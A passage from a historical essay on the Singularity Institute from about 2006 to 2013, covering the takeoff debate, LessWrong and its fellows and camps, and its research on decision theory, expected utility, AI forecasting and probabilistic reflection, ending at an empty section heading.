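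The numbers below are illustrative, and neither man used them. Every project starts at I = 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, so c is 0.1. The last column compares each project with a rival that follows the same rule but starts 10% ahead.

| a | I after 10 years | I after 19 years | I after 20 years | The rival's lead after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 10% |
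| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Infinite | Over 200 times as capable |

Yudkowsky's scenario fits the bottom row best. For a project working alone to win, *a* must stay well above 1 long enough for the project to leave everyone else behind, or *c* must be so large that it wins before anyone can react. He thought both were plausible because computers work much faster than neurons.

Hanson could accept that a is above 1 for the world economy, but not for a project working alone. He thought a project's growth depended mostly on what everyone else had discovered. If all projects share the same ideas, the leading project gains little from its lead, so the last column does not apply.

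Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because a smooth, slow takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The growth rule does not support this. If a is 1.1 in the example above, the curve still reaches infinity, but only after 100 years. After 20 years, I is 9.3, not much more than the 7.4 of ordinary exponential growth. A commenter on his post made the related point that c can take any value and no line separates fast from slow.

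*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same rule and adds another difficulty for the fastest scenarios. Designing, training and testing a new AI takes time, and growth can approach infinity only if that time shrinks towards zero. The most explosive phase would therefore probably end once development time could shrink no further.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made poor predictions about how AI would develop. Hanson expected AIs to use Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common knowledge, well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened with language models. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had advanced much faster and earlier, through large neural networks, than his position had implied. Progress also came mainly from companies with enormous computing budgets that built on one another's published methods, which is closer to the broad economic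 process Hanson described than to a small project in a basement.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI already helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, and leading companies increasingly talk of having an AI do more of the work of building its successor. None of this is enough to determine the value of a, which depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

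## LessWrong and the Visiting Fellows Program, 2006 to 2011

In November 2006, Hanson started Overcoming Bias, the blog on which he and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote there almost every day, mostly about how people reason badly and how they could reason better. His readers became one of the Institute's main sources of recruits.

In 2003 Yudkowsky had hoped to attract programmers with a book on rationality, and the blog now served that purpose. Many people would read about careful reasoning for its own sake, a few would apply it to AI and decide that the Institute was right to worry, and the Institute would invite them to help. Unlike most people at a Summit, regular readers of his essays had already spent months learning how he thought.

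### The Sequences

Yudkowsky arranged many of the essays in series, so readers call the whole collection the Sequences. He finished it in April 2009. One of its main lessons is that people should change their minds by the right amount when they get new evidence. Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing this, and he had already explained it in a 2003 essay, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning".

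Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 80% of those who have it but also gives a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. Then the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

Many people guess about 80% because they forget how rare the disease is. Learning to avoid this mistake is useful whatever a reader thinks about AI.

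In its account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Institute described LessWrong, the site that took over the essays, as an introduction to the biases that matter for "careful thinking about optimal philanthropy" and for the problems of Friendly AI. The site was therefore meant to help both potential donors and potential researchers. The Institute's 2009 tax return listed the Sequences as a charitable program, with expenses of $83,934, alongside the Summit and the Visiting Fellows. In *SIAI Fundraising*, a discussion of the returns, a reader took this for an extra payment to Yudkowsky, who replied that he received only his standard salary that year.

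The method has a weakness as a test of whether the Institute was right. If Yudkowsky teaches someone what good reasoning is, and that person then agrees with him about AI, the agreement is not much of an independent check and is better evidence that the essays were persuasive.

### LessWrong and the Harry Potter story

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. The site ran on software from the discussion site Reddit. Anyone could take part, and readers voted posts and comments up or down, which raised or lowered the writer's "karma". People who met there began to organize local meetups.

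In early 2010 Yudkowsky was trying to turn the Sequences into a book and had got stuck. On February 28 he published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which a scientifically minded Harry investigates magic by experiment. He explained in an author's note that he had begun the story partly to have fun writing again. It brought him a much larger audience, and he kept adding chapters until March 2015. He also continued working on the book. In the spring of 2010 he found that he wrote more when someone sat and watched him, so he recruited one of the visiting fellows to do it. In February 2011 the Institute reported that he was working on two books on rationality.

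There is decent evidence that all this brought in people and money. The Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and wrote that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it there. The Institute had an interest in reporting its own success, but it would have had little reason to invent that detail. Timelines reports that several of the Institute's larger donors first encountered it through the Harry Potter story.

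LessWrong led one new donor to analyze the Institute's tax returns in *SIAI*. The author had never given the Institute money, but pledged enough to send one person to a training camp after reading on LessWrong about the fellows and the summer training that followed them. The author then read eight years of tax returns to decide whether to give more than the pledge, and chose to do so. Few donors do this much research, and essays on careful reasoning probably attract the kind who do.

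### How one reader became a fellow

Mike Blume went through each step of the method on his way to the Institute. Kaj Sotala's *Travel diary, days 38-47* includes a 2010 interview with Blume, from when both were visiting fellows living in the Institute's house.

Blume was a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara when his roommate told him to read the web comic XKCD, which mentioned Reddit, which linked to Yudkowsky's essays. Blume still considered himself a Christian. He had gone through the arguments and then stopped, in case a better argument for Christianity turned up. The essays on self-deception convinced him that he already knew the answer and was avoiding it. He began writing for LessWrong and became one of its higher-rated authors.

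Then Anna Salamon of the Institute proposed a meetup while she was passing through Santa Barbara. The next day she argued to Blume that billions of people might die, so work with only one chance in a thousand of preventing this was worth as much as a sure rescue of several million. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009, and did not go back.

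Salamon's argument is an expected-utility calculation of the kind that Good had endorsed. With about 6.8 billion people alive in 2009, it gives

0.001 × 6.8 billion = 6.8 million lives

The multiplication is right, but the answer depends entirely on the assumed chance of one in a thousand. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected gain is about seven lives, and a physicist could easily save more by giving part of a salary to a good medical charity. Nobody had a way to measure the chance, and some people's work might have made things worse.

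When the Institute advertised for fellows in 2010, it claimed to be working on the world's most important task. One reader asked why anyone should be confident that the Institute could influence the future for the better. Another replied that there were no guarantees, but that hardly anyone else was taking the problem seriously. That is a good reason to want someone to do the work, but it is little evidence that the people at the Institute could do it.

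### The house in Santa Clara

The Institute took its first summer interns in 2008. In June 2009 it replaced the internship with the Visiting Fellows Program, and fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a house in Santa Clara with a list of projects. That December, Salamon (2009) announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that the Institute would now accept fellows on a rolling basis. She wrote that working with the group had "transformed my world" and felt like learning to think.

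According to the May 2010 call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, applicants sent Salamon a résumé and a few sentences about why they wanted to come. They could stay from a week to three months, and the Institute paid for flights, room and board. The criteria included high analytic intelligence and a tendency to win mathematics competitions, but readers were told not to be intimidated. A commenter who had taught competition winners doubted the second criterion, because many of them tackled only problems they were confident they could solve.

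The house was like a student cooperative. Residents took turns cooking for about ten people and argued at all hours. When Blume arrived, the house had one car, which only Salamon could drive, so he learned to drive at 24. Michael Vassar compared the place to a university. Yudkowsky came to the house to work on his book but had little to do with running the program, and one visitor who stayed for two weeks doubted that Yudkowsky had known about the visit.

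The fellows could largely do what they liked. Sotala and some others found this hard to get used to, though Sotala came to prefer it. The house introduced a points system that showed which projects the Institute valued most but still let people choose their own. Some fellows wrote conference papers. Blume helped with the mathematics in one, decided that others were better at it, and turned to running the house's computers, where he set up a private copy of LessWrong for discussing projects. By the time of the interview he was looking for a programming job that would cover food and housing for two or three interns.

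Another fellow stayed for a month around the 2010 Summit. He taught someone to program in C, helped with a grant application to the National Science Foundation, and drafted a paper on what Goodhart's law means for AI. Goodhart's law is an observation from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. It has since become a common explanation for why an AI trained to score well on a measure may stop doing what the measure was supposed to track.

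Still, the program produced less research than the Institute had hoped. In 2010 it asked donors to support a list of papers and expected visiting fellows to help write them. One of its researchers later admitted that the Institute had been too optimistic about how easily skilled visitors could make progress on them. The shortfall isn't surprising, since few people can learn a new subject and finish a paper on it in three months.

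November 2010 was the program's last month in the Santa Clara house. The Institute was looking for a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley, and the fellows lived in temporary quarters over the new year. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, a LessWrong reader planning a visit in January 2011 asked where the house was.

### What the program cost and whom it produced

The best account of the program's cost is Karnofsky's notes from interviewing Jasen Murray, who ran the program, and others at the Institute in February 2011. The program then cost about $15,000 a month. All the fellows received room and board, and Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk also received $1,500 a month each. These stipends totaled $4,500, leaving about $10,500 for everything else.

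At that rate the program cost $180,000 a year, more than a third of the Institute's total spending of about $500,000 and a large commitment for an organization with few permanent staff.

The Institute told Karnofsky, without giving figures, that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. I doubt this. The Institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. If the fellows and people they drew in had given nearly $180,000, they would have supplied about 40% or more of the rest, which included income from Summit tickets. The claim is easier to believe if the program cost much less in its first year, or if the Institute counted gifts it would have received anyway.

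By then the fellows were trying to model friendliness mathematically and to revise a theory of decision-making that LessWrong readers had worked out. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, and what it implies about humanity's chances of settling other star systems.

A few people clearly went from visitor to staff. De Blanc wrote a paper as a visiting fellow in 2009 and was a research fellow by early 2011. Amy Willey Labenz came as an intern in September 2009, uncovered the theft two months later and joined the staff that December. The most important recruit was Luke Muehlhauser, the future executive director, who had become known through his writing for LessWrong. In August 2011, four months after he arrived, his supporters asked LessWrong readers to donate so that the Institute could hire him.

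The program worked better for finding staff than for producing research. Blume thought its main purpose was to start a community of capable people who would keep working on existential risk and think of solutions the Institute had not.

### Boot camp

The Institute ended the fellows program in March 2011 and replaced it with a much more organized one. In *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), it invited people to spend ten weeks, from early June to mid-August, learning "mental skills". Six days a week they would get up, meditate, cook, exercise and attend classes together. They would practise betting at the right odds, learn to draw in order to notice more detail, and try "Rejection Therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. Some would end the summer at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. The Institute paid for airfare, room and board, and promised to run controlled comparisons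 on the participants to find out which exercises worked.

The most detailed criticism came from the LessWrong user Vaniver, who wanted the camp to succeed but expected it to fail. The schedule of eleven hours a day, six days a week, for ten weeks came to 660 hours, worth $5,280 at California's minimum wage. Army recruits can fill that much time with drill, but nobody had shown that mental exercises work the same way. Vaniver advised the Institute to start with a one-week camp, find the mistakes, and then try a longer one. He also thought a monastery would be a better model than an army.

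In April the Institute also announced a one-week course, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), and received 112 applications for just over 20 places. The mini-camp ended on June 4, which gave the organizers four days to learn from it before the boot camp's classes began on June 8.

On the last day of the mini-camp, participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, and a median of 7.5 when asked whether their lives would go significantly differently. These ratings are weak evidence that the camp worked, because people who have just spent an intense week with new friends tend to feel that way whatever they were taught. The organizers knew this and planned to collect more data later. One of their tests was to show strangers photographs of participants before and after the camp's fashion advice and ask which looked better.

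The boot camp participant who started a blog about it and wrote *The first four days* (2011) was more critical. The class on "non-violent communication", a method of describing one's observations and feelings without judging anyone, set off the writer's "woo detector" because its teacher made strong claims with little research behind them. The writer enjoyed Rejection Therapy, but some participants went around Berkeley asking strangers for money, and the writer did not want to live in a city where people did that. Muehlhauser had the class stare into one another's eyes for fifteen minutes, an exercise borrowed from Scientology. He explained in a comment that people should be comfortable holding eye contact for situations where it helps them, such as listening.

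Salamon's classes were closer to the Sequences. In one game, everyone guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, shared their reasons and guessed again, to practise changing their minds by the right amount. The writer noticed a tendency to change too little, but added that the group "didn't keep proper records". This was minor for a first class, but the Institute had advertised the camp as the beginning of evidence-based rationality training.

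Salamon thanked the writer for the criticism and said the Institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programs. She suggested trying the exercises wholeheartedly and judging them afterwards, since it is hard to learn while wondering whether one looks silly. Another commenter warned that so much doubt would stop the exercises from working. Salamon's advice is sensible for learning to draw or dance, but riskier for exercises that may have no effect, because someone who has put real effort into one will want it to have worked.

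Some exercises did seem to help. In *Internal Family Systems*, Lincoln (2011) described a therapy-like technique in which people treat their emotions and drives as separate characters and negotiate with them. He tried it on friends, and some reported success, but it did little for his own procrastination.

The first blog post's writer enjoyed living with ten bright people and expected to benefit from it, but wasn't convinced the lessons would help much. Visitors in the fellows program had also often valued the company most. The Institute had said it would hold several such camps a year if the first went well. The training that became CFAR in 2012 used short courses instead.

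### Complaints about the culture

People joked about cults before the camps began. In *Mini camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, one applicant wondered how to describe the event to parents without making it sound like a cult. Another had told their parents it was a cult, then explained when they stared. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, published in June 2010, had already featured a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" and a website called Overpowering Falsehood.

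The serious worry about the boot camp was consent. Under the announcement, a user called AdeleneDawner asked whether people could opt out of particular exercises, because she never considered herself obliged to do things she had not specifically agreed to. Another commenter supported her and wrote that an immersive camp has cult-like effects whether or not anyone intends them, so applicants needed detailed information in advance. A third had joked that there would be a compulsory seminar on Scientology's beliefs, but deleted the joke after it lost karma. Somebody replied that a site's opinions become uniform when too many people delete whatever is unpopular.

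Critics also complained that, like a cult, the Institute collected money from ordinary supporters and spent it mostly on its own people. Defenders reasonably answered that a research organization's main expense is bound to be its researchers. The Institute also paid for the fellows' and campers' flights, food and housing, whereas a cult would more likely have taken their money.

Other evidence also counts against calling the program a cult. Fellows usually left after a few weeks or months. Participants criticized the classes in public while still living in the house, and the teachers replied politely and went on teaching. Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a cult leader, was hardly involved in the program.

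I think the charge of insularity is much stronger. The Institute chose fellows mostly from people who had already read its essays, housed them with one another and with its staff, and gave most of them room and board but no pay. Someone who had left a doctorate to join, as Blume had, depended on the group for housing, friends and work, which makes it harder to conclude that the group is wrong. When Sotala asked Blume about humanity's chances, Blume answered that "folks smarter than me" put the risk of extinction at something like 60%. He named this deference after Robert Aumann, who proved that ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly disagree.

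If everyone in a house defers to the same few people, then fifteen people who agree provide little more evidence than those few did, even though deferring to better-informed people is often reasonable. Some fellows deferred on research too. One later recalled urging the others to list open problems in Friendly AI, and finding that most thought it better to leave that kind of thinking to other people.

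## Research papers and results, 2009 to 2012

The fellows left the hardest problems to a very small group. When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute in February 2011, Salamon and the researcher Carl Shulman were trying to publish its ideas academically, and De Blanc and Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on AGI at Google. According to Karnofsky's notes, a main question in the theoretical work was how to build a program that can "keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal".

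Such a program needs a way of making decisions that it will not later choose to replace, a utility function that gives it definite answers, and some reason to trust the reasoning of its next version. Between 2009 and 2012 the Institute worked on all three problems without completely solving any of them. It also wrote papers for philosophers and tried to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Because it thought that publishing knowledge useful for building any AGI might help someone build an unfriendly one first, it withheld some ideas, and its output therefore consisted almost entirely of arguments and theorems.

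### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already studied the player and put the million in box B only if it expected the player to take just that box. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and philosophers have argued about it since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

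Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gave the predictor a perfect record over a thousand games. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, used later, the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who treats the choice as evidence about the prediction can work out what each option is worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

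*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) also applies the same formula to the puzzle. By that formula, taking one box is the better choice if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Followers of causal decision theory, who count only what an act will cause, take both boxes anyway, because the predictor has gone and nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. If p is the chance that box B is full, taking only box B is worth an expected p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. But the predictor foresees this reasoning, so players who follow it usually get only $1,000.

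Followers of evidential decision theory choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. They take one box and get rich, but the same rule misleads them elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagined a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. In his example, a gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum, and the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Everyone is better off chewing gum, but an evidential reasoner avoids it because chewing would be evidence of having the gene.

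The puzzle mattered to the Institute because anyone with a copy of an AI's code can run it and see what it will do, so an AI might meet such a predictor. Suppose an AI that follows causal decision theory expects to meet one tomorrow. If it rewrites itself today to take only box B, the rewrite will cause the predictor to fill the box. Under causal decision theory, the rewrite is worth $1,000,000 and leaving the code alone is worth $1,000, so the AI rewrites itself. A programmer who gives causal decision theory to a self-modifying AI therefore cannot count on the AI to keep it. Yudkowsky called a decision theory "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that uses it wishes it used a different one.

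Yudkowsky admitted this test is too strict as it stands. A superintelligence could threaten to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chose boxes by alphabetical order, and then any sensible agent would want to become an alphabetizer. He therefore counted only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not how. Newcomb's problem qualifies, provided the predictor cares only about which boxes the player will take.

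Yudkowsky's own theory starts from two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will each multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not done the sum, and knows only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. The observer gives each answer a 50% chance but should expect both screens to show the same number. Standard causal diagrams cannot represent this, because once the observer knows the complete state of both machines, the diagrams treat any remaining doubts about the two screens as independent, which implies a 50% chance that they disagree. Yudkowsky fixed this by adding an item to the diagram for the answer to the multiplication, which both screens depend on.

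An agent's decision is the result of a computation, and a predictor that simulates the agent runs the same computation. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky advised choosing as though controlling the output of that abstract computation wherever it runs. An agent that does this takes only box B, because the same output also determines the prediction. It chews the gum, because the gene does not run that computation. It also cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

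Causal theorists can cite the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone good at predicting behaviour richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky's argument is strong advice for someone designing an agent, which is what the Institute needed. It is weaker against a person already facing the boxes who asks only what to do now. That person can agree that being built as a one-boxer makes more money and still see no reason to give up the $1,000.

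The theory also has a large gap because Yudkowsky put off the formal algorithm, and the one remaining chapter discussed free choice instead. He wrote that "ask a human mathematician" would do for the moment as a way to find the probabilities of unfinished calculations, but a programmer could not implement that. Seven years later, he and Soares gave formulas for a successor theory, but these required the agent to start with a correct map of what depends on its decision. They called drawing that map perhaps the largest open problem in the field.

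Other people worked on the theory before Yudkowsky published it. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his version soon. In early 2011, the visiting fellows were trying to revise Dai's approach, updateless decision theory. MIRI continued this research, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015) presented it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as necessary for making smarter-than-human AI safe.

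### When expected utility has no value

All these theories have the agent compare expected utilities, which assumes that each option has one. De Blanc, then at Temple University, showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) that this assumption can fail. The paper considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable world, meaning one whose behaviour a computer program could generate. This is the standard idealization of an agent that can learn anything, and the best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

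A simple case shows the trouble. Suppose that the first possible world has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 2, the second has a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −4, the third has a probability of 1/8 and a utility of 8, and so on. Each world then contributes either +1 or −1 to the expected utility, and the total is

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

This sum never settles, so the agent has nothing to compare with its other options.

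De Blanc proved that an agent whose utility function has no upper or lower limit cannot give extreme worlds probabilities small enough to make them negligible. The proof requires a technical condition that holds for any utility function a computer can calculate. A short program can produce an extremely large number. The largest number that the first n programs produce keeps overtaking any quantity that a computer could calculate from n, including the rate at which the agent's probabilities shrink. Infinitely many worlds therefore each add at least 1 to the sum that gives the agent's expected utility. De Blanc built these worlds to fit everything the agent had seen so far and to be unaffected by what it did next, so neither more evidence nor a better plan would help.

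*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved a simpler version, in which the agent's expected utilities converge only if its utility function is bounded. De Blanc also thought that a bounded function might be the simplest remedy. But an agent with bounded utility must eventually care very little about saving more lives, whereas Salamon, in her argument to Blume in Santa Barbara, had multiplied a small chance by billions of lives as though each counted the same.

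The theorem does not directly cover the AI the Institute wanted. De Blanc assumed that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and compared this to a person who cares about perceiving their family but not about the family itself. A Friendly AI should care about the people themselves. De Blanc thought the proof might extend to some such cases but did not show this. Work on the general problem continues, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a well-defined utility function for which an agent has no best policy, because the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step.

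### Papers for academics

Shulman wrote or co-wrote three papers for conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009. "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence", written with Henrik Jonsson, addressed philosophers studying how to make robots behave ethically. These philosophers mostly assumed that machines would be less capable than people and that society could correct them as it went along. Shulman and Jonsson described what changes if that assumption fails. "Which Consequentialism?", written with Nick Tarleton, examined the popular proposal that a machine should bring about the best consequences. Consequentialist theories disagree about whose welfare counts and how to add it up, so a programmer would still have to choose among them. "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" discussed states racing to build a superintelligent machine and the prospects for an agreement between them.

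Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" (2011) was written for AI researchers. He had noticed that people new to the problem of Friendly AI tend to propose a simple goal as the solution, or to object that nobody should constrain an AI at all. He answered that the problem was solvable but not simple, and that builders should begin by having the AI learn human values in detail. He had made essentially the same argument in 2004 against giving an AI ten commandments, but this version appeared in conference proceedings.

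"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), by Muehlhauser and Salamon, is the best short statement of the Institute's case from these years. It argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value or benefit them enormously. In 2000 Yudkowsky had hoped to finish by 2005 or 2010, but by 2012 the Institute held that nobody could say with confidence whether AI was near or far.

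### Forecasts and a misread column

The Institute also built a website, The Uncertain Future, where people could make their own forecasts. Visitors entered estimates, including how much computing power a brain needs, how fast hardware would improve and how likely a war was to interrupt progress. The site combined these into a curve showing the chance of human-level AI by each year. The curve adds no information to the visitor's estimates, but making one is a good way to catch inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to sufficient hardware by some date, and a 50% chance to sufficient software if the hardware exists, should put the chance of both at 30%, and may be surprised by how low that is.

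The most widely noticed forecasting paper was "How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To" (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala, the former visiting fellow. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on its behalf and collected 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 included a timeline.

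Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The first was that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them, and the data did not support this. The second was that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. Many predictions did fall in that range, whether made in the 1950s or the 2000s. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

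MIRI has since added a notice to the newsletter that the paper's findings rest on a dataset error. The research group AI Impacts found the mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts. The database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which could describe an expert who gave a bare opinion or a layperson who relied on an expert. They put experts who had argued from a model or a trend in the other group, along with laypeople who had done the same. Both groups therefore included experts and laypeople, so their similarity was not evidence about expertise.

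The notice covers more than the mistake affects. The clustering at 15 to 25 years depends only on when people made their predictions and what dates they gave, not on the misread column. That finding has a separate weakness, since someone who expects AI in 80 years has less reason to publish a prediction. But the error removes the best evidence for the paper's most striking suggestion, that knowing about AI does not help anyone predict it.

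### The workshop of November 2012

The Institute's most original mathematical result came from an experiment in Berkeley from November 11 to 17, 2012. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google worked together on one problem. The Institute mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether such problems could be solved in a week. It thought the team had only a small chance of an important result.

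Logicians have known since the 1930s that a consistent mathematical system strong enough to be useful cannot prove its own soundness, only that of weaker systems. An AI that adopted a new version of its code only after proving that the version's reasoning was sound would therefore have to make each version a little less capable of mathematics than the last.

A related obstacle is Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth from the 1930s. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states it for arithmetic: no formula in the language of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the true sentences of that language. With such a formula, one could write a sentence G that amounts to "G is not true", and G would be true if and only if it was not. So a system cannot fully describe which of its own statements are true.

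Christiano's idea was to give up truth and use probability. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the result the following March, a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own "subjective probability" function. Write P(φ) for the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence φ. The reasoner can talk about P and can satisfy this reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

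if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In words, whenever a probability lies strictly between two limits, the reasoner is certain that it does.

A probabilistic version of the liar sentence shows how this avoids paradox. Let W be the sentence "the probability of W is less than 30%". If the reasoner gave W a probability of 20%, it would be certain that this was below 30%, and so certain of W, whose probability would then have to be 100%. If it gave W 40%, it would be certain that W was false, and the probability would have to be zero. Only a probability of exactly 30% is consistent. The reasoner is then certain that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it cannot tell whether it is below 30%.

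The 2013 principle gets around Tarski's theorem by giving up a little precision. The reasoner knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but not always exactly. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), by other logicians, proves that even a very modest theory becomes inconsistent if a reasoner that is certain of something must always be certain that it is certain. The 2013 principle avoids this because it requires certainty only that a probability lies within a range.

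*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that no probability function definable within arithmetic can give 100% to every truth of arithmetic, because its definition would also define arithmetic truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

Logicians already had another solution, which was to call sentences like G neither true nor false. The paper objects that the language then cannot express which sentences are undefined, and that many important sentences may be undefined. With probabilities, a reasoner can assign a degree of belief to every sentence.

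The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it, and the team had not worked out whether an AI could use it to trust its successors. A reader also noticed that the main theorem in the first draft was trivial as stated, because a missing mark made it apply to the wrong language, although the proof established the stronger claim. The mathematician John Baez nevertheless wrote about the result on his blog, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) reports that Christiano presented it at Harvard that October. No earlier work by the Institute had drawn this kind of attention from mathematicians.

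### The prize for Hibbard

In December 2012 the Institute gave Bill Hibbard a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at a conference in Oxford. Yudkowsky had once said that Hibbard's design for a machine that loves people would be fatal. Hibbard's paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", proposed an AI that works in two stages. It first learns a model of the world, including what people value, without otherwise acting on the world, and only then uses that model to choose actions. This addressed Hibbard's 2003 complaint about *Creating Friendly AI*, that nothing safe guided the AI until it was clever enough to understand its goal.

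The prize shows that the Institute was willing to reward a former opponent, but it is weak evidence that an independent research field existed. The newsletter that reported the award also announced that Hibbard had become a research associate of the Institute, along with Herreshoff, Bárász and Benja Fallenstein.

### How outsiders received the work

The newsletter reported more than 30 research papers, and Muehlhauser listed over 50 pieces of original research on LessWrong, by contributors such as Dai and Fallenstein. The venues are a better indication of the papers' quality than the number of papers.

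| Year | Paper | Authors | Where it first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "Changing the frame of AI futurism" | Rayhawk, Salamon and three others | European philosophy and computing conference |
| 2009 | "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" | Shulman | The same conference |
| 2009 | "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" | Shulman, Jonsson | Asia-Pacific philosophy and computing conference |
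| 2009 | "Which Consequentialism?" | Shulman, Tarleton | The same conference |
| 2009 | "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI" | de Blanc | Online preprint |
| 2010 | "Timeless Decision Theory" | Yudkowsky | The Institute itself |
| 2011 | "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" | Yudkowsky | AGI conference proceedings |
| 2012 | "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Muehlhauser, Salamon | Academic essay collection |
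| 2012 | "How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To" | Armstrong, Sotala | Beyond AI conference proceedings |
| 2013 | The probabilistic logic result | Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Bárász | Online draft |

None of these first appeared in an academic journal, although the Institute had told Karnofsky in 2011 that it was pushing to publish in journals to test itself. Karnofsky doubted that philosophy papers were relevant to the Institute's mission. The Institute admitted in the newsletter that it had spent its first 12 years mostly building a movement, and promised to spend much more of its money on research in 2013.

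Some AI researchers doubted that the institute was studying the right thing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Jacob Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers generally considered a system's reasoning about itself an important problem. He also questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood the inner workings of its perception system. Yudkowsky was happy to use such a system inside a Friendly AI, as long as it did not control how the AI rewrote itself.

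The probabilistic approach made the most progress, mostly through work by MIRI's own researchers and collaborators. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses probabilities to let programs predict one another without contradiction, even when each program's behaviour depends on the other's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that a computer could in principle run, which the 2013 proof did not. Over a sequence of questions about whether its own probabilities fall within given limits, the reasoner becomes almost certain of the right answers, except where a probability is too close to a limit. But it may need an enormous amount of computing time, and the paper still does not solve the problem of when an AI should trust a new version of itself.

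## Money, donors and staff, 2000 to 2013

The Institute's research group stayed small partly because the Institute had little money. For its first five years it could barely support one researcher. From 2006 it depended on a few wealthy donors, above all Peter Thiel. Its annual income first passed a million dollars in 2012, its last full year under the old name.

### The accounts

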